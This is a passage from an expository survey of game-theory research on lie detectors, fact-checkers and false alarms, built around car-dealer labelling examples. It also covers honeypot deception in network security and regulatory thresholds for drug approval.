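This differs from Dziuda and Salas's result because the committed dealer wanted to lie about every faulty car but held back, since too many lies would have made the word "sound" worthless. The detector removes some of his lies, so he can tell more without making the word worthless. Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022), a blog post on Min and Ederer's paper, explains the result through the receivers' threat to ignore the sender. The sender tells the truth just often enough to keep them listening, and a weak detector doesn't change what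 they would get by ignoring him.

The dealer can compensate in this way until he is lying about every faulty car. Let μ be the share of cars that are sound, t the probability of soundness that buyers require, and ℓ the share of faulty cars that the dealer labels "sound". Buyers accept an unflagged "sound" if

μ / [μ + (1 − μ)ℓ(1 − q)] ≥ t.

The dealer raises ℓ until the two sides are equal. With no detector, this gives a lying rate of

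ℓ₀ = μ(1 − t) / [t(1 − μ)],

and with a detector it gives ℓ₀/(1 − q). The lying rate reaches 100% when q = 1 − ℓ₀, which is Min and Ederer's threshold. It equals the share of faulty cars that the dealer would have admitted to if buyers had no detector.

For the 90 cars, the threshold is 0.5. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, a detector would have to catch more than 57% of false incriminations before it helped the judge. If the car buyers insisted on a 90% chance of a sound gearbox, the threshold would be about 0.94. Such demanding buyers already get honest labels on most faulty cars, so a detector has to be very good to add anything. (A low enough rate of false alarms costs the dealer some sales but leaves the buyers' payoff unchanged.)

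### Why the dealer lies about sound cars

Above the threshold, the dealer already lies about every faulty car, and he starts lying about sound ones too. Suppose q = 0.75 and he labels every car "sound". The detector flags 45 of his 60 lies, and he sells the 45 unflagged cars. Of those, 30 are sound, so an unflagged "sound" is right two times in three. Buyers would accept it if it were right only half the time, so he can label some of the sound cars "faulty" and still sell the unflagged cars he labels "sound".

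The sender's best rule is to label 16 sound cars and 4 faulty ones "faulty". The false label doesn't hurt sales of the sound cars. The detector flags 12 of the 16 false labels as lies, which proves to buyers that those gearboxes are sound. It misses the other 4, and buyers can't tell those cars from the 4 faulty ones. A car labeled "faulty" but not flagged therefore has an even chance of having a sound gearbox, and that is enough for buyers to take it.

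The dealer has sold 4 faulty cars under a true label, which the detector never flags. If he had labelled them "sound", he would have expected to sell only one. The other 14 sound cars, labelled "sound", offset the 14 undetected lies under that label. He sells 48 cars in all, three more than if he had labelled every car "sound". Below the threshold this scheme fails, because he needs all his sound cars under the "sound" label to offset the undetected lies.

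The table extends the example to other detection rates.

| Detection rate q | Faulty cars labelled "sound" | Sound cars labelled "faulty" | Cars sold | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 93% | 53% | 53% | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 96% | 81% | 42% | 0.455 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 98% | 34% | 0.495 |

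The receiver's payoff here is half the share of decisions that are correct. A payoff of 0.333 means that buyers are right about 60 cars in 90, the same number as if they refused every car, and a payoff of 0.40 means that they are right about 72. At q = 0.99, nearly every label is false and buyers rarely make a mistake.

Above the threshold, buyers gain because the dealer's labels become more revealing, not because of the flags themselves. At q = 0.75, 56 of the 70 cars labelled "sound" are faulty and 16 of the 20 labelled "faulty" are sound, so a buyer who ignored the flags and assumed the opposite of each label would also be right about 72 cars. The dealer writes such revealing labels only because buyers have a detector and act on it. Min and Ederer prove that the sender's messages, taken without the flags, become less informative as q rises to the threshold and more informative after that.

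The dealer has no such response to an inspection that reveals a car's condition whatever its label. Min and Ederer note that the labels then matter only for cars the inspection misses, so he still lies about half of the faulty ones. If an inspection covered half of the 90 cars, buyers would be right about 75 of them, compared with 60 for a lie detector with q = 0.5. With these parameters, the inspection is better at every rate below 1. In the last section's example, where owners could not commit to a policy, the lie detector was better above a rate of about 0.94.

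A lie detector can also force a dealer to reveal information when he would rather leave his cars unlabelled. Suppose 60 of the 90 cars are sound, so that buyers would take every car if it had no label. If the dealer has to label them, his best rule at low detection rates is to call every car "faulty". The detector then flags only sound cars, which buyers take. They also take the unflagged cars as long as q is no more than 0.5, because each still has at least an even chance of having a sound gearbox. Above 0.5, he can no longer sell every car. Min and Ederer think this case matters when the sender cannot stay silent, as with a prosecutor in court.

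### Commitment that sometimes fails

Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time. They take the idea partly from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), in which a central bank usually issues its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. In the dealer's case, the published rule determines some of the labels and he chooses the rest freely. Buyers know how often the rule applies but not which cars it applies to.

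Suppose the rule applies one time in three. The dealer is then free to choose the label for 40 of the 60 faulty cars, and he would call them all "sound" if buyers trusted that label. Even if his rule labels the other 20 truthfully, the detector misses 40(1 − q) lies, which is more than the number of sound cars, 30, whenever q is below 0.25. Buyers therefore refuse any car labelled "sound" without a flag. The dealer can sell a sound car only by labelling it "faulty" and hoping the detector flags the lie. As q approaches 0.25, he sells up to 7.5 cars on average, all of them sound, and the buyers' payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.375.

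At q = 0.25, the number of missed lies falls to 30 and an unflagged "sound" becomes believable. The dealer's sales jump to 60 cars, half of them faulty. The buyers' payoff drops back to 0.333 because the slightly better detector has made the dealer credible. Their payoff stays there until q = 0.5, then rises to 0.417 at q = 0.75, compared with 0.40 when the dealer is fully committed. Min and Ederer prove that, at any given q, more commitment never hurts the sender and never helps the receiver.

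The drop in the buyers' payoff depends on dealers behaving oddly at values of q just below it, where they call good cars bad in the hope that somebody will correct them. If dealers won't do that, the buyers' payoff is 0.333 up to q = 0.5, and no improvement in the detector hurts buyers.

When the sender makes no commitment, Min and Ederer's December 2025 formulas give a similar drop in the receiver's payoff at q = 0.5, from nearly 0.417 to 0.333. This contradicts the 2022 version of their paper, which claims that a receiver facing an uncommitted sender always gains from a higher q.

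Lying about sound cars requires almost complete commitment. In this example, the dealer's reporting rule has to apply at least 93% of the time. Buyers accept an unflagged car labelled "faulty" only while no more than about 7% of faulty cars carry that label. But once buyers accept such cars, "faulty" becomes the safest label for a faulty car, and a dealer who was free to choose would put it on all of them. The other response, lying more about faulty cars to offset a weak detector, requires much less commitment.

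### More states and vaguer words

With three or more states, a committed sender can make a lie detector useless at any q, even if the detector is perfect. Suppose that 15 of the 30 sound gearboxes are new and 15 are worn, and that buyers only care whether a gearbox works. The dealer can use the labels "new", "worn" and "faulty". He labels the new gearboxes "worn" and the worn ones "new". He also gives each of those labels to 15 faulty cars, and labels the other 30 faulty cars "faulty".

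Every report of "new" or "worn" is now a lie, whichever car it describes. The detector flags a share q of these lies, at the same rate for cars with working and faulty gearboxes. A car reported as "new" therefore has an even chance of having a working gearbox, whether or not the report is flagged. Buyers still buy all 60 cars, as they did without a detector.

Min and Ederer's proof uses the same device for any number of states above two, with a receiver who chooses between two actions according to the average state she expects. Each message is either true in every state where the sender uses it or false in all of them, so a flag gives the receiver no new information. This is impossible with only two states, because the dealer can sell faulty cars only by giving them the same label as sound ones, and that label is true of one group and false of the other.

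Vague labels work just as well, even with two states. The dealer adds the label "sound or faulty", which is true of every car. He puts it on all 30 sound cars and 30 faulty ones, and admits that the rest are faulty. He never lies, so there are no lies to detect, and he sells 60 cars at every q. In Balbuzanov's model, vague statements helped the buyer because she could read them as the lowest figure they allowed. These buyers can't do that, because they know from the published rule that half of the cars with the vague label are sound.

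These constructions work only if buyers know the dealer's code exactly and accept its odd use of words. The dealer's commitment gives each label a meaning that has little to do with its words, so a buyer who took "new" literally would misread it.

When buyers have more actions to choose from, even a weak detector can reduce what the dealer earns. Suppose buyers lease a car if its gearbox is at least 25% likely to be sound and buy it if the chance is at least 75%, and the dealer earns 60% as much from a lease as from a sale. If a third of the cars are sound, his best policy without a detector leaves some buyers believing the chance is exactly 25% and the others believing it is 75%, so he earns something from every car. With a detector, a buyer who saw a false "sound" flagged would know that the gearbox was faulty, and the dealer would lose the lease. Min and Ederer prove that in cases like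 this any q above zero lowers the sender's payoff. A weak detector leaves the payoff unchanged only if the prior expectation is low enough or high enough.

### Can a sender bind himself?

Kamenica and Gentzkow use examples to defend the assumption that a sender can commit. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Schools choose coarse grading policies before they know how particular students will do. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it.

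In these examples, the sender commits to a way of gathering or summarizing information and then reports the result truthfully. They give less support to Min and Ederer's model, in which the sender commits to making false statements at a known rate. Min and Ederer open with the example of Donald Trump, whose rate of false claims rose during his presidency while the press paid more attention to checking them. But no politician publishes a rule for how often he will say something false, and the rise could have had many other causes.

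Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, describe two meanings of "lie" in research on committed senders. In some models, a sender lies by departing from the policy he announced. In others, including Min and Ederer's, he lies by sending a message that doesn't match the state, so a dealer who has promised to mislabel half of his faulty cars lies each time he mislabels one, even though he is following his policy. The definition affects the results. Min and Ederer report that Luo and Rozenas, who define a lie as misreporting the result of the announced procedure, find lying only at intermediate detection rates.

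Min and Ederer treat full commitment as a benchmark. They say it is debatable whether full commitment or no commitment is the more plausible extreme, and they offer their results on partial commitment as evidence that their conclusions don't depend on assuming either extreme.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender who, without committing to a policy, runs experiments in private and shows the receiver only the results he likes. He can do as well as a fully committed sender if he can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a suitably bad response to anything unexpected. But he can't fabricate results in this model, so the finding applies better to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor than to a dealer who writes false labels.

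Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022) proposes a test that fits the dealer better. It assumes that the receiver can observe how often the sender uses each message, but not whether he uses it in the right cases. A policy is credible if the sender can't gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping the frequency of each message the same. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) uses the same restriction on the sender to partly describe the possible outcomes of long-run cheap talk.

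The dealer's policy below the threshold passes this test. Suppose he swaps the labels of a sound car marked "sound" and a faulty car marked "faulty". Before the swap, he sells only the sound car. Afterwards, he sells the sound car if the detector flags its label, which happens with probability q, and the faulty car if the detector misses its label, which happens with probability 1 − q. He still expects one sale, so he has no reason to cheat.

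Above the threshold, the policy fails. At q = 0.75, the dealer is supposed to put 20 "faulty" labels on 16 sound cars and 4 faulty ones. If buyers trust him to do so, he can put all 20 on faulty cars instead and raise his expected sales from 48 to 60. Buyers who counted only labels wouldn't notice the switch, but buyers who counted flags would, because no "faulty" label would be flagged. As with partial commitment, it is easier to believe that he will tell the extra lies about faulty cars than that he will lie about sound ones.

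Buyers may also not trust a dealer whose rule requires him to act against his own interest. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) proposes policies that never require the sender to send a message he likes less than revealing nothing. The dealer's rule meets this condition when buyers would refuse an unlabelled car, because he could not have sold a faulty car by staying silent either. He would still prefer to write "sound", so he needs the auditor.

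### Which equilibrium, and what a flag costs

Commitment settles which equilibrium to expect. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the sender's announced policy fixes what his messages mean, so the receiver can't treat them all as noise. This lets Min and Ederer say how lying changes with q, which is harder in cheap talk. They still assume that a buyer who is indifferent takes the car, but this assumption matters little. Without a detector, for example, a dealer could lie about 29 faulty cars instead of 30, and buyers would then strictly prefer to buy.

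Their rules for choosing among equilibria and policies matter more. When commitment is partial or absent, they pick the equilibrium that the sender likes best. With three or more states, the sender may have several equally good policies, and they consider the one that is best for the receiver. This strengthens their negative result, because the detector does not help even when the sender breaks ties in the receiver's favor.

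The most damaging objection is that Min and Ederer's sender minds being flagged only because of what the receiver learns from it. They acknowledge that a dislike of lying would have largely the opposite effect. Marginal Revolution makes a similar point about voters, who can't punish politicians for lying in this model and might do better with a detector if they could.

Suppose each flag costs the dealer the profit on three sales, perhaps because customers complain. Lying about a faulty car wins a sale with probability 1 − q and loses the profit on three with probability q, so it pays only while q is below 0.25. As q rises toward 0.25, the share of faulty cars he lies about increases from 50% to 67%. Above 0.25, he stops lying, and the buyers learn the condition of every car. With a larger penalty, he stops at a lower q.

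Real senders may dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler had students play this game with the same prior and threshold, and the senders did not lie more at higher detection rates. In *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) suggest another reason for restraint. Most of the senders they asked to persuade someone told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie, and senders wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. A sender with that belief would lie less than a detector makes possible.

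## Detectors that also flag true statements

In most of the models so far, the detector never flagged a true statement, so an honest sender had nothing to fear from it. Real detectors miss some lies and also flag some true statements. For example, fact-checkers sometimes reject accurate claims and courts disbelieve honest witnesses. When honest senders can also be flagged, a detector that catches more lies may deter fewer lies.

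Suppose an online marketplace runs a detector over sellers' descriptions of their cars and fines a seller L for every flag. A false description earns the seller an extra G, whether or not the detector flags it. A liar expects to pay qL in fines and an honest seller expects to pay rL, so honesty pays only if

(q − r)L ≥ G.

For example, a seller might gain 5 by lying and pay a fine of 10 whenever a statement is flagged. If the detector flags lies with probability q = 0.8 and true statements with probability r = 0.1, lying raises the seller's expected fine by 7, which is enough to deter it. With q = 0.95 and r = 0.5, lying raises the expected fine by only 4.5. The second detector catches nearly every lie but doesn't deter lying, because even an honest seller can expect to pay 5 in fines.

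Economists who study courts reached the same conclusion. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* explains that in standard models of deterrence, such as Png's (1986), acquitting the guilty makes crime more attractive and convicting the innocent makes honesty less attractive. In the formula above, raising r by one point does exactly as much harm as lowering q by one point. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that the two errors are not equally harmful when people are risk-averse. False alarms then weaken deterrence more than missed lies do, because a successful lie makes the seller richer, and a risk-averse person minds a fine less when richer.

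### How much a flag costs the sender

The marketplace sets its fine by rule, whereas in the sender-receiver models the penalty comes from how the receiver reacts to a flag. She has little reason to react if most flags are false.

Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector flags 90% of lies (q = 0.9) and 1% of true statements (r = 0.01). Out of 100,000 statements, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 true statements. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct, so a buyer who walked away from every flagged car would usually be walking away from a seller who told the truth.

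If buyers ignore the flags for this reason, a flag costs sellers nothing and lying pays again. But as sellers lie more, a larger share of the flags is correct. Suppose buyers act on a flag only if it is at least as likely to be right as wrong. They start to act when the share of statements that are lies reaches

r / (q + r).

That share is 1.1% for this detector and 11% for the one with q = 0.8 and r = 0.1. If the share of lies were lower, buyers would ignore the flags, and sellers who gain from lying would lie more. At this share, buyers are indifferent between acting on a flag and ignoring it, and in equilibrium they act on just enough flags to make sellers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If each rejection costs the seller 10 and a lie gains the seller 5, buyers with the second detector act on about 71% of flags.

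The marketplace can reduce lying further by committing to fine every flagged seller. But if the fines deterred every lie, every flag would be false and only honest sellers would be fined. If the marketplace reviewed each case afterwards, it would want to cancel the fines, and sellers who expected this would start lying again.

### False alarms and the committed dealer

Min and Ederer add false alarms to their model of a sender who commits to a reporting policy. In the last section's example, 30 of the dealer's 90 cars had a sound gearbox, and buyers bought a car only if the chance of a sound gearbox was at least 50%. With q = 0.25 and no false alarms, the dealer lied about 40 faulty cars and sold 60 cars in total.

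Suppose the detector also flags 5% of true statements. The dealer still labels all 30 sound cars "sound", but the detector flags an average of 1.5 of them. Buyers refuse those cars, since most cars with a flagged "sound" label are faulty. The other 28.5 sound cars can offset only 28.5 undetected lies, so he lies about 38 faulty cars instead of 40. He sells 57 cars. Buyers avoid 1.5 faulty cars they would otherwise have bought but miss 1.5 sound ones, so they are still right about 60 cars.

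Min and Ederer prove that, for any detection rate below their threshold, the sender loses and the receiver gains nothing if false alarms are rare enough. They also prove that the sender does worse than with no detector whenever r is above zero but below q. He can sell 60 cars only if every car he sells has exactly an even chance of being sound and no sound car goes unsold. False alarms make this impossible because some sound cars with a given label are flagged and others are not, and flagged and unflagged cars with that label have different chances of being sound. When r equals q, the flags carry no information and he sells 60 cars again.

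More frequent false alarms can help the buyers. In this example with r = 0.1, Min and Ederer's formulas imply that the dealer does best by reversing his labels. He writes "faulty" on all 30 sound cars and on 25 faulty ones, and "sound" on the other 35. Buyers take every car labelled "faulty", whether or not it is flagged. He sells 55 cars, one more than under his usual kind of rule, and the buyers are now right about 65 cars. As with his other lies about sound cars, this depends on his commitment to the labelling rule.

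### Senders who gain from false alarms

The dealer loses a sale when the detector flags his truthful claim that a car is sound. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study a sender who benefits from such mistakes because he wants the receiver to guess wrong whatever the true state is.

In their example, the sender is a network defender who installs honeypots, decoy computers that exist only to trap and study intruders. The receiver is an attacker who wants to attack the real systems and avoid the honeypots, while the defender wants the opposite. Real systems usually look busy and honeypots usually look idle, but the defender can fake either appearance. The attacker has a detector that flags a fake appearance with probability q and a genuine one with probability r.

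Suppose the attacker believes every unflagged appearance and disbelieves every flagged one. A fake then fools him with probability 1 − q, where q is the probability that the detector flags a fake, and a genuine appearance fools him with probability r, the probability of a false alarm. If q = 0.9 and r = 0.3, a genuine appearance fools him three times in ten and a fake once in ten, so the defender does better with the truth. If q = 0.7 and r = 0.1, these probabilities are reversed and the defender does better with a fake.

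The attacker adjusts to this, and the equilibrium depends on the share of honeypots. The table applies the results of Pawlick and colleagues to these two detectors, assuming that both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the attacker.

| Share of honeypots | Appearances if q = 0.9, r = 0.3 | Appearances if q = 0.7, r = 0.1 | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | All busy or all idle | All busy or all idle | Always attacks |
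| 12.5% to 25% | All busy | All idle | Always attacks |
| 25% to 75% | 75% genuine | 25% genuine | Uses appearances and flags |
| 75% to 87.5% | All idle | All busy | Never attacks |
| Above 87.5% | All busy or all idle | All busy or all idle | Never attacks |

Outside the middle range, one kind of system is so common that no flag would change the attacker's guess, so he ignores the detector. In the middle range, the defender can't keep all systems looking alike, because the attacker would act on the flags and the defender would then gain by changing how one kind of system looks. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that without a detector the defender could keep all systems looking alike whatever the share of honeypots.

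With q = 0.9 and r = 0.3, a quarter of the appearances in the middle range are fake, which is the share r/(q + r) at which half of the flags are correct. The attacker believes every unflagged appearance and disbelieves five in six flagged ones. With q = 0.7 and r = 0.1, three-quarters of the appearances are fake, and the attacker disbelieves every flagged appearance and one in six unflagged ones.

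Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if q + r is above 1 and conservative if it is below 1. They prove that, with equal stakes and a unique equilibrium, at least half of the sender's messages are true under an aggressive detector and at most half under a conservative one. Around q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, a tiny adjustment that moves q + r from just below 1 to just above it raises the share of true messages from 20% to 80%.

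They suggest choosing an aggressive detector if truthful communication is a goal in itself. But the extra truth doesn't help the attacker here. In the middle range, the attacker guesses right 75% of the time with either detector in the table. The defender tells the truth more often under the aggressive detector only because doing so has become a better way to mislead the attacker.

The attacker does better with q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, guessing right 80% of the time, although q − r is still 0.6. From numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues propose that the receiver gains from a larger q − r and, for a given q − r, does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags true statements. They leave the general proof to future work, but with equal stakes their equilibrium implies both claims within the middle range, where the receiver is right with probability

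½ [1 + (q − r) / (1 + |q + r − 1|)].

A better detector can also help the sender. Suppose 10 systems in 100 are honeypots. With a poor detector, the attacker ignores the flags and attacks everything. With q = 0.95 and r = 0.05, he attacks on average 85.5 of the 90 real systems and 0.5 of the 10 honeypots. The defender saves 4.5 real systems but loses 9.5 chances to study an attack, so he benefits overall if attacks on real systems do enough damage. With the payoffs that Pawlick and colleagues used, the defender did best against the most accurate detector when 10% of systems were honeypots, but against the least accurate one when 40% were.

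### Where to set the threshold

Many detectors score how suspicious a statement looks and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both q and r. Suppose the scores of true statements form a bell curve around 0 and those of lies form one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives q = 0.84 and r = 0.16. This threshold maximizes q − r, so it deters lying most for a given fine. If the fine is 10 and the gain from lying is 5, nobody lies, because lying raises the expected fine by about 6.8.

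A designer who only wanted to minimize mistakes would choose a different threshold. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, that threshold is about 4.5. The detector then flags only about four true statements in a million, but it catches fewer than 1% of lies and deters nobody. The best threshold for deterrence flags any score that a lie is more likely to produce than a true statement is, so unlike the threshold that minimizes mistakes, it doesn't depend on how common lies are.

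*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* uses this distinction to compare legal systems. It argues that the common-law standard of proof may give people the strongest incentives to behave well, while the higher standard in civil-law countries may be a compromise between encouraging good behavior and avoiding wrong verdicts.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), a regulator commits to a threshold for approving drugs, and companies then decide whether to apply. A company knows how good its drug is and pays for the trial, but it can't falsify the results. In the marketplace, false alarms encouraged lying because honest sellers faced the detector too. Here, a company with an ineffective drug can avoid the test by not applying, so it is no more tempted to apply when the regulator rejects good drugs. False alarms may instead lead companies with good drugs to decide that applying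 isn't worth the cost.

The regulator's threshold, α, is the chance that a drug exactly as good as existing treatments will pass the trial. Such a drug is worth submitting only if α times the revenue from approval covers the cost. For cancer drugs, Hossain and colleagues use a median fixed cost of about $650 million. If approval is worth $5 billion, and ignoring the cost per patient, the company breaks even at an α of about 0.13. At that threshold, no company with a worse drug applies, so the regulator approves no ineffective drugs. A stricter threshold keeps more good drugs off the market without preventing any more ineffective ones from being approved, so the best threshold is never below the break-even point. Tetenov (2016) had already bounded the rate of wrongful approvals by a ratio of cost to profit, according to *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024).

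The break-even point differs from drug to drug. It is 0.05, the US Food and Drug Administration's usual threshold, for a cancer drug that earns about $13 billion. A threshold of 0.13 would suit the $5 billion drug but could lead companies to seek approval for ineffective drugs with larger markets. Hossain and colleagues reply that an ineffective drug would rarely earn that much, because people would discover after approval that it didn't work. That may be true, but in their model a company's revenue depends only on approval.

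A regulator who looks only at submitted drugs can misjudge the effect of changing the threshold. Loosening it attracts drugs only slightly better than existing treatments, and these often fail their trials. The regulator can therefore reject a larger share of the good drugs submitted even though more good drugs reach the market.

Some senders can also tamper with the evidence the detector uses. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) studies an attacker who alters messages to make an intrusion look normal, at some penalty to himself. The detector catches as many intrusions as it can while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. If its designer doesn't expect tampering, the detection rate falls exponentially with the amount of distortion, and it reaches zero when distortion carries no penalty. A detector designed to anticipate tampering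 catches more intrusions, but still fewer than it would if nobody tampered. A detection rate measured on people who weren't trying to evade the detector therefore probably overstates the rate for people who are.

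## Detection that depends on the claim: chosen inspections and larger lies

The detectors so far caught every lie at the same rate, but the chance of detection can also depend on the claim. A buyer who has to pay for inspections will inspect some cars and not others, depending on what the owner claims. An owner who exaggerates a lot is also usually easier to catch than one who exaggerates a little.

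### Nobody inspects if nobody lies

Sadakane and Tam study an owner who, like Dziuda and Salas's owners, always wants a higher price. After hearing his claim, the buyer can pay c for a test that shows with certainty whether the claim is true, but not what condition the car is in. She can't commit in advance to running the test.

If every owner told the truth, the tests would never find a lie, so she would stop paying for them. Owners could then say anything, and their claims would convey nothing. She can therefore learn from owners only if some of them lie.

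Suppose a share w of the owners who make a certain claim are lying. The honest owners' cars have an average condition of T and the liars' cars an average of F. The test lets her pay each group its own average, which reduces her expected squared error by

w(1 − w)(T − F)².

This is zero if nobody lies or if everybody does. She tests the claim only if this gain is at least c.

In one of Sadakane and Tam's examples, cars are equally likely to have any condition from 0 to 1, and a test costs 25/288. Owners of cars between 0.25 and 0.5 say so, and everyone else claims "at least 0.5". Of 100 owners, 50 make that claim truthfully, with cars worth 0.75 on average, and 25 make it falsely, with cars worth 0.125 on average. The formula then gives a gain exactly equal to the cost of the test, so she is indifferent between testing the claim and accepting it.

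She pays 0.542 when she doesn't test a claim of "at least 0.5", 0.125 when she catches a liar, and 0.375 when an owner admits to a middling car. If she tests 40% of the "at least 0.5" claims, a liar also gets 0.375 on average. An owner whose car is below 0.5 therefore can't gain by switching claims, as long as he cares only about the average price.

### The buyer gains only from deterrence

The buyer's expected loss in this example, including the cost of tests, is 0.078, compared with 0.083 if she learned nothing. Her loss is lower because 25 owners describe their cars modestly, which they do only because she might test a bolder claim. The test results add no net benefit, since each test costs exactly what it is worth to her. If she tested nothing and owners kept describing their cars the same way, her loss would still be 0.078.

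Sadakane and Tam prove that the same is true of the buyer's best equilibrium. Testing a claim is worth only what it costs, and at most half of the owners who make a claim she tests are lying. This equilibrium has just enough liars to make her willing to test, and if a test were worth more than it cost, owners would be lying more than necessary.

When all conditions are equally likely, this equilibrium divides owners into three groups. With a test cost of 0.01, owners of cars above about 0.25 state the exact condition. Owners of cars between 0.05 and 0.25 all give the same vague but true description, which the buyer never tests because telling those cars apart would be worth less to her than the tests would cost. Owners of cars below 0.05 lie by claiming a condition above 0.25. In the version that Sadakane and Tam work out, the owners of the worst cars claim the highest conditions.

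The buyer tests most often the claims that would earn a liar the most, even if they are rarely false. About half of the claims just above 0.25 are lies, but she tests almost none of them, because such a lie earns hardly more than the vague description. Only about 1% of claims that a car is perfect are lies. She still tests 85% of them (again assuming that owners care only about the average price), because an undetected lie would earn the owner of a scrap car 0.99.

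In Dziuda and Salas's model, checks are automatic and free, so the buyer has no reason to accept vague claims to save on tests, and owners whose goods are in middling condition state that condition exactly.

The threat of a test is credible only if the buyer has enough doubt about the owner. Sadakane and Tam show that an equilibrium with tests exists only if c is below 0.25 and the average condition of cars is below

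½ + √(¼ − c).

When a test costs 0.09, the limit on the average car's quality is 0.9. Above that, too few owners can be lying for a test to be worth its cost. A low average causes no such problem. Sadakane and Tam compare this to police who interrogate a suspect only if they already think he is probably guilty.

When most cars are bad, a vague claim can be more useful than an exact one. Suppose 80 cars in 100 are scrap, 10 have a condition of 0.8 and 10 are perfect, and a test costs 0.2025. Testing the claim "0.8" is never worthwhile, because even if half of those making it were lying, the test would be worth only 0.16. But suppose the owners of the 20 good cars all claim "0.8 or better" and 20 owners of scrap cars copy them. The honest owners' cars are on average 0.9 better than the liars' cars, so the test is worth 0.2025, exactly its cost. The buyer tests everyone who makes the claim,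 and owners of 0.8 cars can separate themselves from owners of scrap. The buyer's loss is 0.083, slightly less than the 0.085 she could achieve with exact claims. Sadakane and Tam suggest that in a market full of poor products, a broad quality standard may serve consumers better than a narrow one.

### Why learning less can help

Suppose the test revealed the car's condition at the same cost. As in the mechanic's case, a liar would have nothing to lose from being caught, so the buyer could learn nothing from the claims. She would have to test every car or none, and her loss would be the smaller of c and 0.083.

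A test that only exposes lies still deters the owners in the middle. The table solves Sadakane and Tam's equations for four costs.

| Cost of a test | Liars per 100 owners | Vague but honest | Exact and honest | Buyer's loss if the test only exposes lies | Buyer's loss if it reveals the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 3 | 10 | 87 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
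| 0.04 | 7 | 40 | 53 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 |
| 0.09 | 8 | 60 | 32 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |

The buyer would pay 0.09 to learn only whether certain claims are false, but she wouldn't pay that much to learn the condition of a car picked at random. The owners who make those claims have either very good cars or very bad ones, so she has more to gain from telling them apart.

In the earlier example with an automatic detector, an inspection that revealed the condition of half the cars did better than a lie detector with q = 0.5. Here the lie detector does better because the buyer can choose which claims to test. She doesn't test vague claims, and she tests bold ones just often enough to keep the owners of middling cars from making them.

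This advantage depends on which equilibrium the two sides play. With a test that only exposes lies, there is always an equilibrium in which every owner says the same thing and the buyer tests nothing. A test that reveals the condition rules this out whenever it costs less than 0.083, because the buyer then inspects every car. At a cost of 0.01, the lie test leaves her about 0.001 better off than the other test in its best equilibrium, but 0.073 worse off in its worst. A cautious buyer might reasonably prefer the test that reveals the condition.

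The assumption of equal costs probably understates the case for testing claims, though. When a politician says what a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found, a fact-checker only has to read the report to check the statement. Checking the finding itself is much more work. Sadakane and Tam see their result as support for fact-checkers who publish verdicts on politicians' statements instead of explaining the underlying issues.

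### A fact-checker who commits

In Levkun's (2022) *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, a third party checks claims and announces in advance how often it will check each one. A check either shows whether the claim is true or fails and shows nothing, so it can confirm a true claim as well as expose a lie.

Suppose 40 of 100 cars have a sound gearbox, and buyers will buy a car only if the chance that its gearbox is sound is better than even. A check works 80% of the time. All 40 owners of sound cars claim a sound gearbox, and so do at least 40 of the other 60. If the fact-checker checks every claim, it confirms 32 of the sound gearboxes, and those cars sell. Buyers refuse the rest, including the sound cars whose checks failed. Without checks, no cars would sell. More checking therefore benefits owners as well as buyers, whereas Min and Ederer's committed dealer never gains from better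 detection.

Levkun's fact-checker should check either every claim or none. If buyers gain 0.5 from each sound car they buy, 80 checks produce a gain of 16, so they are worth making if each costs less than 0.2. Halving the number of checks halves both the gain and the cost, so checking only some claims is never better than both checking all of them and checking none. Sadakane and Tam's buyer, by contrast, tests only some claims, because she has to keep liars indifferent and can't promise to make tests she would rather avoid.

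Checking doesn't deter lies in this example, because owners of faulty cars sell nothing whether they lie or not. If checks never failed and the fact-checker promised to check every claim, those owners could just as well stay silent. If they did, the fact-checker would make only 40 checks and find no lies. The 40 sales would be worth 20 in total to buyers, so the policy would be worthwhile at any cost below 0.5 per check. A buyer who hadn't committed to checking would stop paying for checks that never found a lie. Levkun suggests that a fact-checker might keep its promise in order to protect its reputation.

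Buyers may be better off with a biased fact-checker. One that cared only about owners, and valued each sale at 1, would check every claim at any cost below 0.4, twice the limit for one that cared only about buyers. As Levkun acknowledges, this comparison depends on how the two sides' gains are measured. It holds when owners gain more from persuading buyers than buyers gain from the truth. But when most cars are sound and buyers would buy without a check, a fact-checker that favored owners would check nothing, while one that wanted to stop sales might check everything.

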